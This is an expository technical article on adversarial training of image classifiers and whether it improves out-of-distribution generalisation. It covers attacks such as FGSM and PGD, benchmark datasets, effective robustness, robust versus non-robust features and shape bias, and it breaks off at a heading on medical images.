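# Adversarial Training and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Image Classifiers

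## What are adversarial training and out-of-distribution generalisation?

Adversarial training means training a classifier on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to increase the classifier's error. Researchers developed it mainly as a defence, after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network give absurd answers. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a classifier's ability to stay accurate on images that differ systematically from its training data, such as photographs taken in fog, or cartoons of animals that the training set showed only in photographs. The two subjects developed largely separately, but are linked by the hope that a classifier trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes will also cope better with large changes that were not designed to fool it. Some experiments support this hope and others do not.

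### From a classifier to an attack

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a score for each class in a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each typically on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network computes the scores using many adjustable numbers called parameters, collectively written θ. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on image x with true label y. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right class, and large when it assigns the probability to a wrong one.

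The gradient of the loss describes how the loss changes as each parameter or pixel changes. At each training step, an optimiser uses the gradient for the parameters, θ, to adjust them in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of images. In standard training, these images are unaltered apart from ordinary augmentation such as cropping and flipping. The same calculation can also give the gradient for the pixels. Holding θ fixed and moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss produces an adversarial example, which is an input altered within a stated limit to raise a model's error, usually with little visible change.

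The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change, and it has no meaning without a norm, which measures that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets every value move by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image move that far, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 6.1, so budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used typical budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes.

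*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a change of four steps out of 255 can matter because its effects add up across pixel values. Suppose the score for a class is linear, so that the classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight and sums the products, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 4/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, every change increases the score, which rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6. In the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, a lead of 23.6 over another class means odds of more than ten billion to one. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.06. When the directions match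 the weights, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε.

Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network's output is linear around a given input. It found that the output between an image and its adversarial version consists of many different linear pieces, more than along a random direction. The linear example still shows how small aligned effects can add up to a large change when the input has many dimensions, but this is probably not the whole cause of the weakness.

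### One step, many steps, and training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, carries out this attack on a real network in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves each value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Because the loss of a network bends, a single long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. It starts at x or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves each value by a small step α. Then comes the projection Π, which for the ℓ∞ norm simply means clipping: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. The procedure repeats from the new point, with a fresh gradient:

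xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer than that.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked whether PGD was missing much stronger attacks by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting altered images were far apart, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The evidence is good, but an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

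The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over labelled images (x, y) from the training distribution, and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for parameters that keep the loss low under that attack. In practice, the program attacks the current network on each batch, then updates θ on the altered images with their original labels. Adversarial training is therefore training on adversarial examples that are recomputed against the current model at each step, because examples computed for earlier parameters may no longer work. It trains a network against a search over pixel changes, whereas domain-adversarial training and generative adversarial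 networks train two networks, or two parts of one, against each other.

Generating the attacks makes training slower. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) report in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that training with FGSM takes about twice as long as usual, and that each further PGD step adds roughly the same amount of time again. They also warn that FGSM training works as well as PGD training for small perturbation budgets, but for larger ones it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists one-step attacks but fails against iterated ones.

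Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered test images from the training distribution. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy on test images that an attacker has altered within a stated limit. Adversarial training raises adversarial robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy.

### Where the idea came from

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced the first adversarial examples for deep networks. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. In one set of examples, altered photographs of different things were all classified as "ostrich". A classifier still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under random noise so strong that people could hardly read them, while adversarial changes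 about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the adversarial examples were also misclassified by networks with other architectures and by networks trained on a separate half of the data.

Researchers were interested in whether adversarial training improves generalisation from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adding adversarial examples to training might improve the network, and tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The gain appeared only when they also generated adversarial changes to the network's internal layers, and their method of searching for adversarial examples was too slow for wide use.

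FGSM removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and freshly computed adversarial ones. They described the method as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data. Error on clean MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The gains on clean digits were real but small, and they were measured on new digits from the same source, which is a much easier test than a shifted distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that, unlike ordinary augmentation, which imitates changes a test set is likely to contain, adversarial training uses inputs that almost never occur in nature. Mądry and colleagues shifted attention to security. Their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under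 the strongest attacks they ran, and their formula became the reference point for nearly all later work.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on unattacked images from a shifted distribution with the same classes. Spratling (2023) points out in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that every image outside the training set is new to the classifier to some degree, so any line between in-distribution and OOD images is arbitrary. A claim about OOD accuracy therefore needs to specify the shift.

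*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides distribution shifts into synthetic and natural ones. Synthetic shifts come from modifying existing images. The main kind is corruption, which degrades an image with, for example, noise, blur, fog or compression. Natural shifts come from collecting real images differently, for example from another website or in another style, such as paintings instead of photographs. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exactly reproducible, but nobody can list in advance all the ways one collection of photographs may differ from another.

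A second division, which overlaps with this one, is between diversity shift and correlation shift. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) describes OOD-Bench, a benchmark that measures how much of each a dataset contains. Under diversity shift, the test images contain things that the training images lacked. Under correlation shift, the features are familiar but their connection with the label has changed. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a classifier can score well by recognising grass, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. Grass is then a spurious feature, one that only happens to accompany the label, while the cow's shape is a core feature, one that determines the label.

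Three other settings have their own literatures. In domain generalisation, a model trains on one or more domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on a domain that was not in its training data. Forgery detectors face a continuing version of this problem, because new methods of making fakes keep appearing while the labels "real" and "fake" stay the same. In transfer to a new task, the classes change too, so researchers start from the learned features and retrain some or all of the network on the new labels. Transfer performance is not strictly OOD accuracy, but it also tests whether adversarial training yields features that are useful beyond the original task.

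Most of the evidence comes from a small number of public test sets.

| Test set | Contents | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities | Corruption |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with the same 15 corruptions and five severities | Corruption |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs, gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure | New source |
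| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet | New source |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs from 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 network got them wrong | New source, hard cases only |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | New style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the ImageNet classes | New style |
| Waterbirds | Water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, which usually match in training | Broken spurious correlation |
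| PACS | Seven classes as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, with one style held out | Unseen domain |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the two corruption sets to measure average performance over many degradations, rather than performance under the worst change an attacker can find. Their summary metric for ImageNet-C, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors on each of the 15 corruptions by those of AlexNet, an early network, and averages the results. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better; a standard ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Other papers report plain accuracy, and some, such as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), use only the harshest setting, so ImageNet-C scores from different papers may not be comparable.

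ImageNet-A results can mislead for a different reason. The "A" stands for "adversarial", but it refers to the selection of hard photographs, whose pixels are unaltered. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than the ResNet-50 used in the selection score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while better networks improve very steeply. A method that lowers clean accuracy by a few points can therefore look very poor on ImageNet-A for that reason alone.

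### Effective robustness

Differences in clean accuracy also make comparisons on the other sets hard to interpret. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-V2 by following the original collection process as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, a similar period of uploads and the same instructions to the paid labellers. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, apparently because the new images were slightly harder. Across a wide range of networks, however, accuracy on the new set was close to 1.11 times accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. Anything that makes a network better on ordinary ImageNet will therefore make it better on ImageNet-V2, even if the network has no special resistance to shift.

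Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as OOD accuracy beyond what clean accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the clean accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the trend fitted to standard models. (They fitted the trend on a transformed scale; the straight line of Recht and colleagues is good enough for an illustration.) Take a standard network with 76% clean accuracy. The line puts it at 1.11 × 76 − 20.2, or 64.2%, on ImageNet-V2. Suppose that an adversarially trained version has 70% clean accuracy and 60% on ImageNet-V2. For a network at 70% the line predicts 57.5%, so the effective robustness of the new version is +2.5 points. Anyone who actually has to classify the shifted images would still do better with the standard network, by 4.2 points.

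Taori and colleagues call that second comparison relative robustness. It is the OOD accuracy of the model with the intervention minus that of the model without it, here −4.2. They hold that an intervention is useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive, and this seems right. A gain in effective robustness alone may be a clue to what the network has learned, but it does not make the network a better tool. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) still uses the measure to report its results, against baselines that include adversarially trained networks.

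### Two neighbouring questions

Papers on "robustness" and "OOD" often measure something other than OOD accuracy. One example is adversarial robustness on shifted data, which is measured by shifting the images and then attacking them. Li and colleagues compiled these scores for hundreds of networks. The CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks best on ordinary test images had an accuracy of 93.2% on those images without an attack and 70.7% under attack. On shifted images, averaged over corruptions and natural shifts, its accuracy was 76.0% without an attack and 44.4% with one. Its OOD accuracy is the 76.0%. The 44.4% measures security in changed conditions, so the large fall from 70.7% to 44.4% does not show that adversarial training is bad for OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues also count unfamiliar types of attack as a distribution shift, and accuracy under those attacks is a third, separate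 measure.

OOD detection is a less closely related task, which aims to recognise when an image belongs to none of the known classes and decline to label it. Spratling attributes the confusion to the word "distribution", since in OOD generalisation the inputs change but the set of labels stays the same, while in detection the labels change too. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the same distinction between entirely new objects and familiar objects in a new setting or style, and studies the latter. Success at one task can hurt performance on the other. For example, a classifier that recognises odd-looking telephones may also be more likely to label an unknown gadget a telephone.

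### Why small changes might prepare a classifier for large ones

In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large general-purpose models, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) present adversarial training, with little qualification, as a technique for improving OOD generalisation. They reason that repeated training on worst cases smooths the boundaries between classes, and that smoother boundaries are less sensitive to shifts in the input. In their discussion of limitations, they acknowledge that such methods show "varying degrees of success across different domains". The general claim therefore rests on a plausible mechanism whose scope needs examining.

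Adversarial training against small changes can also protect against surprisingly large random noise. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Ford and colleagues that errors under Gaussian noise imply nearby adversarial examples. For example, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each of an image's 150,528 pixel values changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 39. If 1% of such noisy images cross a flat boundary between two classes, the boundary must be only 0.23 from the original image, because very little of the noise is in the direction of the boundary. Doubling that distance reduces the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Defending against every change up to the doubled distance can therefore protect against random changes about eighty times as large. Kireev and colleagues found that training within a tiny ℓ2 budget gave protection well beyond that budget.

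Adversarial training also discourages non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label until an attacker makes a small change to the image, and favours robust features, which still predict it after the change. If the non-robust features are also the ones that fail to carry over to new data, a network without them should generalise better.

Neither argument covers every shift. The noise calculation assumes that the change points in a random direction, but fog or a painted style alters the whole picture in a coordinated way. As Kireev and colleagues note, common corruptions lie very far from the clean image in any ℓp norm (the family that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2), where the min-max objective gives no guarantee. The hope about features can also fail, because a robust feature is not necessarily a core one. For example, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 cannot turn the green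 field behind a cow into a beach, so an adversarially trained network has no obvious reason to stop using the field.

Taori and colleagues tested for this link in 204 ImageNet models. Among the non-standard models, resistance to ℓp attacks had practically no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = −0.05), while the correlation for resistance to corruptions was 0.24. This is strong evidence against a benefit under every shift, though a correlation across such varied models cannot rule out gains from a well-chosen perturbation budget. However, resistance to ℓp attacks was the best predictor, among the synthetic robustness measures, of consistent answers across neighbouring video frames, where the natural changes are small.

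## How does adversarial training change the features a classifier learns?

Adversarial training makes networks rely more on outlines and less on surface texture, and people find the resulting networks' gradients easier to interpret. It is much less clear whether the patterns these networks rely on are the right ones for classifying shifted data.

### A definition of robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

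E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

which means that it tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, or robust for short, if this remains true after the worst change that the budget allows:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

The simplest features are linear. Suppose f measures how far an image lies from the average image along one direction in pixel space, divided by the standard deviation σ of the images along that direction. An ℓ2 change of length ε can shift f by at most ε/σ, so a feature with usefulness ρ has a worst-case average of ρ − ε/σ. If ρ and ε are both 0.5, a feature with σ = 5 has a worst-case average of 0.4 and is robust, while one with σ = 0.5 has a worst-case average of −0.5 and points to the wrong class. A linear feature is therefore fragile when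 images vary little along its direction. In photographs such directions are mostly fine-grained patterns, because most of the variation lies in broad areas of light and dark. Nothing in standard training discourages using the fragile feature, since it predicts the label as well as the robust one.

### Separating the two kinds of feature

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain both robust and non-robust features by building altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which mainly one kind predicts the label. To isolate robust features, they first trained a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its activations in the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those of the first image. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. The features the network uses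 therefore still predict the label, while the rest of the adjusted image comes from the random image and should not predict it.

They trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the procedure using activations from a standard network.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
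| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on images rebuilt using the adversarially trained network saw no adversarial examples during training. It still had 48.2% accuracy under the weaker attack, so its robustness must come from the training images.

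Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They changed each training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the images look almost unchanged, but their labels are wrong. When the new classes were chosen at random, a network trained on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images with their true labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

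In a harder version, each image took the label of the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned to recognise the visible dog would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero on the true labels, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones. When an adversarially trained network supplied the changes to the CIFAR-10 images, the corresponding accuracies were only 25.2% and 5.8%. The useful signal must therefore have come from fragile patterns that standard networks use and adversarially trained networks largely ignore.

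These results also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, a pattern Szegedy and colleagues had noticed. Separately trained networks pick up similar non-robust features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network.

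### Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature

Other adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing for another network to learn. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack to push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same data, on the right one. These attacks fooled the target 99.3% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network in only 1.7% of cases, compared with 82.5% for ordinary ℓ2 attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the new adversarial examples scored 2.8% on the true labels, compared with 33.2% for a network trained on ordinary ones.

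Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can produce adversarial examples, using a task in which the data have no fragile direction. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule would tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. When a network was trained until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, its prediction changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

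The formal definition is also open to criticism. Nakkiran considers it empty because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust function that agrees with it on all the real data. The experiments are stronger evidence, since a network could not learn to classify new images from such arbitrary functions. Both sides agree that not all adversarial examples come from useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise.

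Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much each successful attack changed the copies' average output. They divided this by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack changed features that all the copies use, and a value near 0 means it exploited a bug in one network. For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at the usual budget of 8/255, where nearly all successful attacks therefore work through shared features.

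Adversarial training protected against both kinds of attack. The average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the shared features rose from 0.013 (about 3/255) in the standard network to 0.051 (about 13/255) in the adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues compared this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against small changes to the network's parameters instead of to the pixels. That method more than halved the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255, but the change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013.

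This distinction matters for OOD accuracy because bugs are fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied standard augmentation (small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes), about 86% of the examples built to exploit bugs returned to the correct class, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong class. An unattacked photograph is therefore unlikely to trigger a bug by accident, so removing bugs should do little for OOD accuracy. Removing non-robust features could change OOD accuracy much more, in either direction, because a standard network uses them on every image.

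Crawford and colleagues also found that a network trained on the rebuilt images had 2.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They report that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had interpreted this kind of gap as a sign that robust features are not enough for robustness. The new measurements suggest that the network had learned non-robust features despite the filtering. Most successful attacks on it changed shared features, and images rebuilt from its activations looked like those from a standard network. Filtering the data once apparently does not determine which features a network learns, so the attacks have to continue throughout training.

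### Gradients and inverted images

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, plotted this gradient as a map, averaging it over 100 noisy copies of each image to reduce speckle. The maps for standard networks remained noisy. Those for adversarially trained networks were sparse and followed the outline of the object, even when the image's texture had been replaced with that of a painting. But a network adversarially trained against small geometric distortions, instead of changes to pixel values, had maps much closer to those of a standard network.

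Researchers can also work backwards from a network's internal activations to an image. Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations in the last hidden layer matched those produced by a real photograph. The result resembled the photograph when the network was adversarially trained, but not when it was a standard network. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can therefore produce nearly the same activations in a standard network.

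Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how large this mismatch with human perception is. They started from noise and increased the score for a class until the network assigned it more than 90% probability. After collecting many such images, they estimated how many dimensions the collection spreads across, using the participation ratio:

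d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the collection along one of its principal directions. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the others, d equals k. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently accepts an enormous number of images that no person would recognise. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment.

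Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as adversarial robustness rose, but it was still about 250 in the most robust networks. Images generated from noise were recognisable as animals only for the most robust networks, and only in the classes with the fewest dimensions, such as deer, with 80. Images from a network with 43% accuracy under attack still looked like noise. Adversarial training therefore makes a network's perception more like that of people, but large differences remain.

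### Shape and texture

The outlines in the gradient maps suggest that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape to recognise objects. The standard test for this comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018), which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with the skin of an elephant as "Indian elephant", whereas people usually classify such images by shape.

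Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran this test on three architectures. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 25% matched the shape for standard networks and about 67% for adversarially trained ones. They also altered photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy would not distort the comparison. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes from 4.0% to 22.3%, but lowered its accuracy from 58.0% to 34.5% on photographs cut into squares and shuffled, which destroys the shape but keeps most of the texture.

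Lower clean accuracy does not explain the change. Zhang and Zhu included a deliberately undertrained standard network, whose accuracy on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, was 69.0%. When the photographs were given painted textures, it correctly classified 9.8% of those it had originally got right. The figure was 16.8% for the fully trained standard network and 22.1% for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 1/255, the smallest budget. Training with a budget of 8/255 gave 19.8%, so most of the benefit on these images came from very weak attacks.

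*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) extended the comparison to 17 kinds of altered or unusual image and to transformers, a newer type of network that compares all parts of an image with each other. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the tests. Adversarial training used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Test images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | XCiT-S12 transformer, standard | XCiT-S12 transformer, adversarial | People |
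|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.8 | 63.9 | 82.0 | 72.3 | – |
| Conflicting cues, shape counted as correct | 17.4 | 43.1 | 25.6 | 46.8 | 77.6 |
| Silhouettes | 48.1 | 58.8 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 75.3 |
| Painted textures | 34.4 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 |
| Sketches | 61.3 | 60.5 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 91.6 |
| Uniform noise | 38.0 | 26.3 | 55.6 | 40.5 | 55.4 |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6 | 29.3 | 98.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 |
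| Average over all altered sets | 54.5 | 53.1 | 68.9 | 60.6 | – |

Relying more on shape did not improve OOD accuracy overall. For ResNet-50, the average fell by 1.4 points. This understates the loss because the average includes the images with conflicting cues, where an answer counts as right only if it follows the shape. Without them, the fall is about 2.8 points. The loss on low-contrast images accounts for the whole fall, since the remaining 15 sets show a small average gain. The transformer lost more, including on painted textures, where the standard version had done better than people.

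A network that had become better at recognising shapes should do better on sketches, which have outlines but almost no natural texture, but neither network improved on them. A network can classify images by shape rather than texture when the two conflict merely because it has become worse at using texture. Chen and colleagues labelled each unit inside the networks by the visual concept it responded to most reliably, and found that adversarial training reduced GoogLeNet's object detectors by 20% and its detectors for parts of objects by 26%, while colour detectors doubled and texture detectors rose by a third. These simple, general-purpose units may be one reason why adversarially trained features transfer well to new tasks, but they aren't evidence that the network has acquired a human concept of form.

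Gavrikov and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Fine texture consists of rapid changes from pixel to pixel, or high frequencies, while shape depends on low ones. Small attacks can easily disturb the high frequencies, so adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to them. On this account, adversarial training should help only if the altered images have about the same mix of frequencies as the training set, and should hurt when the mix is very different, as with uniform noise or reduced contrast. This fits most of their results, but they acknowledge that it does not explain why painted textures became easier for the older networks and harder for the transformers. Low contrast may hurt for a more direct reason, because it makes all the differences between pixels small and the network has learned to ignore small differences.

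The gap between networks and people also depends on the test. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews a comparison of 52 networks in which adversarially trained ones had a stronger shape bias than earlier networks, but still relied much more on texture than people did. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), Tartaglini, Vong and Lake found that networks prefer shape when the test is closer to the ones psychologists give to children. "Shape bias" is therefore best understood as a score on a particular test, and adversarial training consistently raises that score by a large amount.

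### Theories of the change

Ilyas and colleagues worked out one case mathematically. The images of two classes form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how widely the images spread in each direction. If the directions vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training within an ℓ2 budget learns the true mean, but replaces the covariance with

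Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ increases with the budget. In effect, the classifier treats every direction as noisier than it is, and exaggerates most, in relative terms, where the true variance is small.

A broad direction with mean 1 and variance 1 and a fine one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01 separate the classes equally well, and the standard classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73, so the fine direction's contribution to the average score falls from a half to about 8%. The same calculation gives a reason for the interpretable gradients. The gradient of this classifier is its list of weights, and its angle to the line between the two class means falls from 79 to 35 degrees. Following the gradient therefore makes an image look more like a typical member of the other class.

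In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied two-layer networks whose inputs each combine a few features from a long list. They proved that standard training leaves many neurons with a large weight on the features they detect and small weights on a great many others. They call these small weights a dense mixture. Suppose the list has 10,000 features, an input contains 100 of them at strength 1 with random signs, and the mixture gives each feature a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The mixture's contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 0.1. But if an attacker adds 0.01 of every feature, with signs that match the weights, the added contributions total 1, even though the change is only a tenth as long as the input. Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and keeps the main features, which the paper calls feature purification.

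Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead assume that the data already contain both robust features, which are strong but sparse, and non-robust features, which are weak but spread densely through the image. They proved that a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the non-robust features under standard training, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones. The two theories have different implications for distribution shift. If adversarial training only purifies the features a network already has, the network still recognises objects by the same evidence, but if adversarial training replaces one set of features with another, OOD accuracy depends on which set remains valid in the new data.

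A third account is that adversarial training changes how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 dimensions can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This works well when few features are present at once, but each feature slightly disturbs the others, and an attacker can add up these disturbances. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition causes adversarial examples, and they found that adversarial training reduces it. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that this happens because the network drops its non-robust features and so has fewer to store.

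Elimadi tested how adversarial training changes learned features, using a small network trained to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Of these features, 30 were strong and labelled robust, and 70 were weak and labelled non-robust. After adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the average input length, the network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity (the share of features absent from a typical input). At the two highest levels, a network with standard training dropped none.

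The match is perfect, but the experiment is a toy reconstruction task with no images or classes, and its design makes the result likely. The robust features were 30 times as strong as the others, so leaving one out adds about 900 times as much squared error. At the highest sparsity, the attack could also move an input by roughly five times the largest value a non-robust feature can take. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training had already led to more dropped features in an earlier test. Chen and colleagues provide some weak support from a real network. They found that a unit in AlexNet responded to 22.4 distinct concepts on average after adversarial training, compared with 26.1 after standard training, as one would expect if fewer features shared each unit.

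### Non-robust features in medical images

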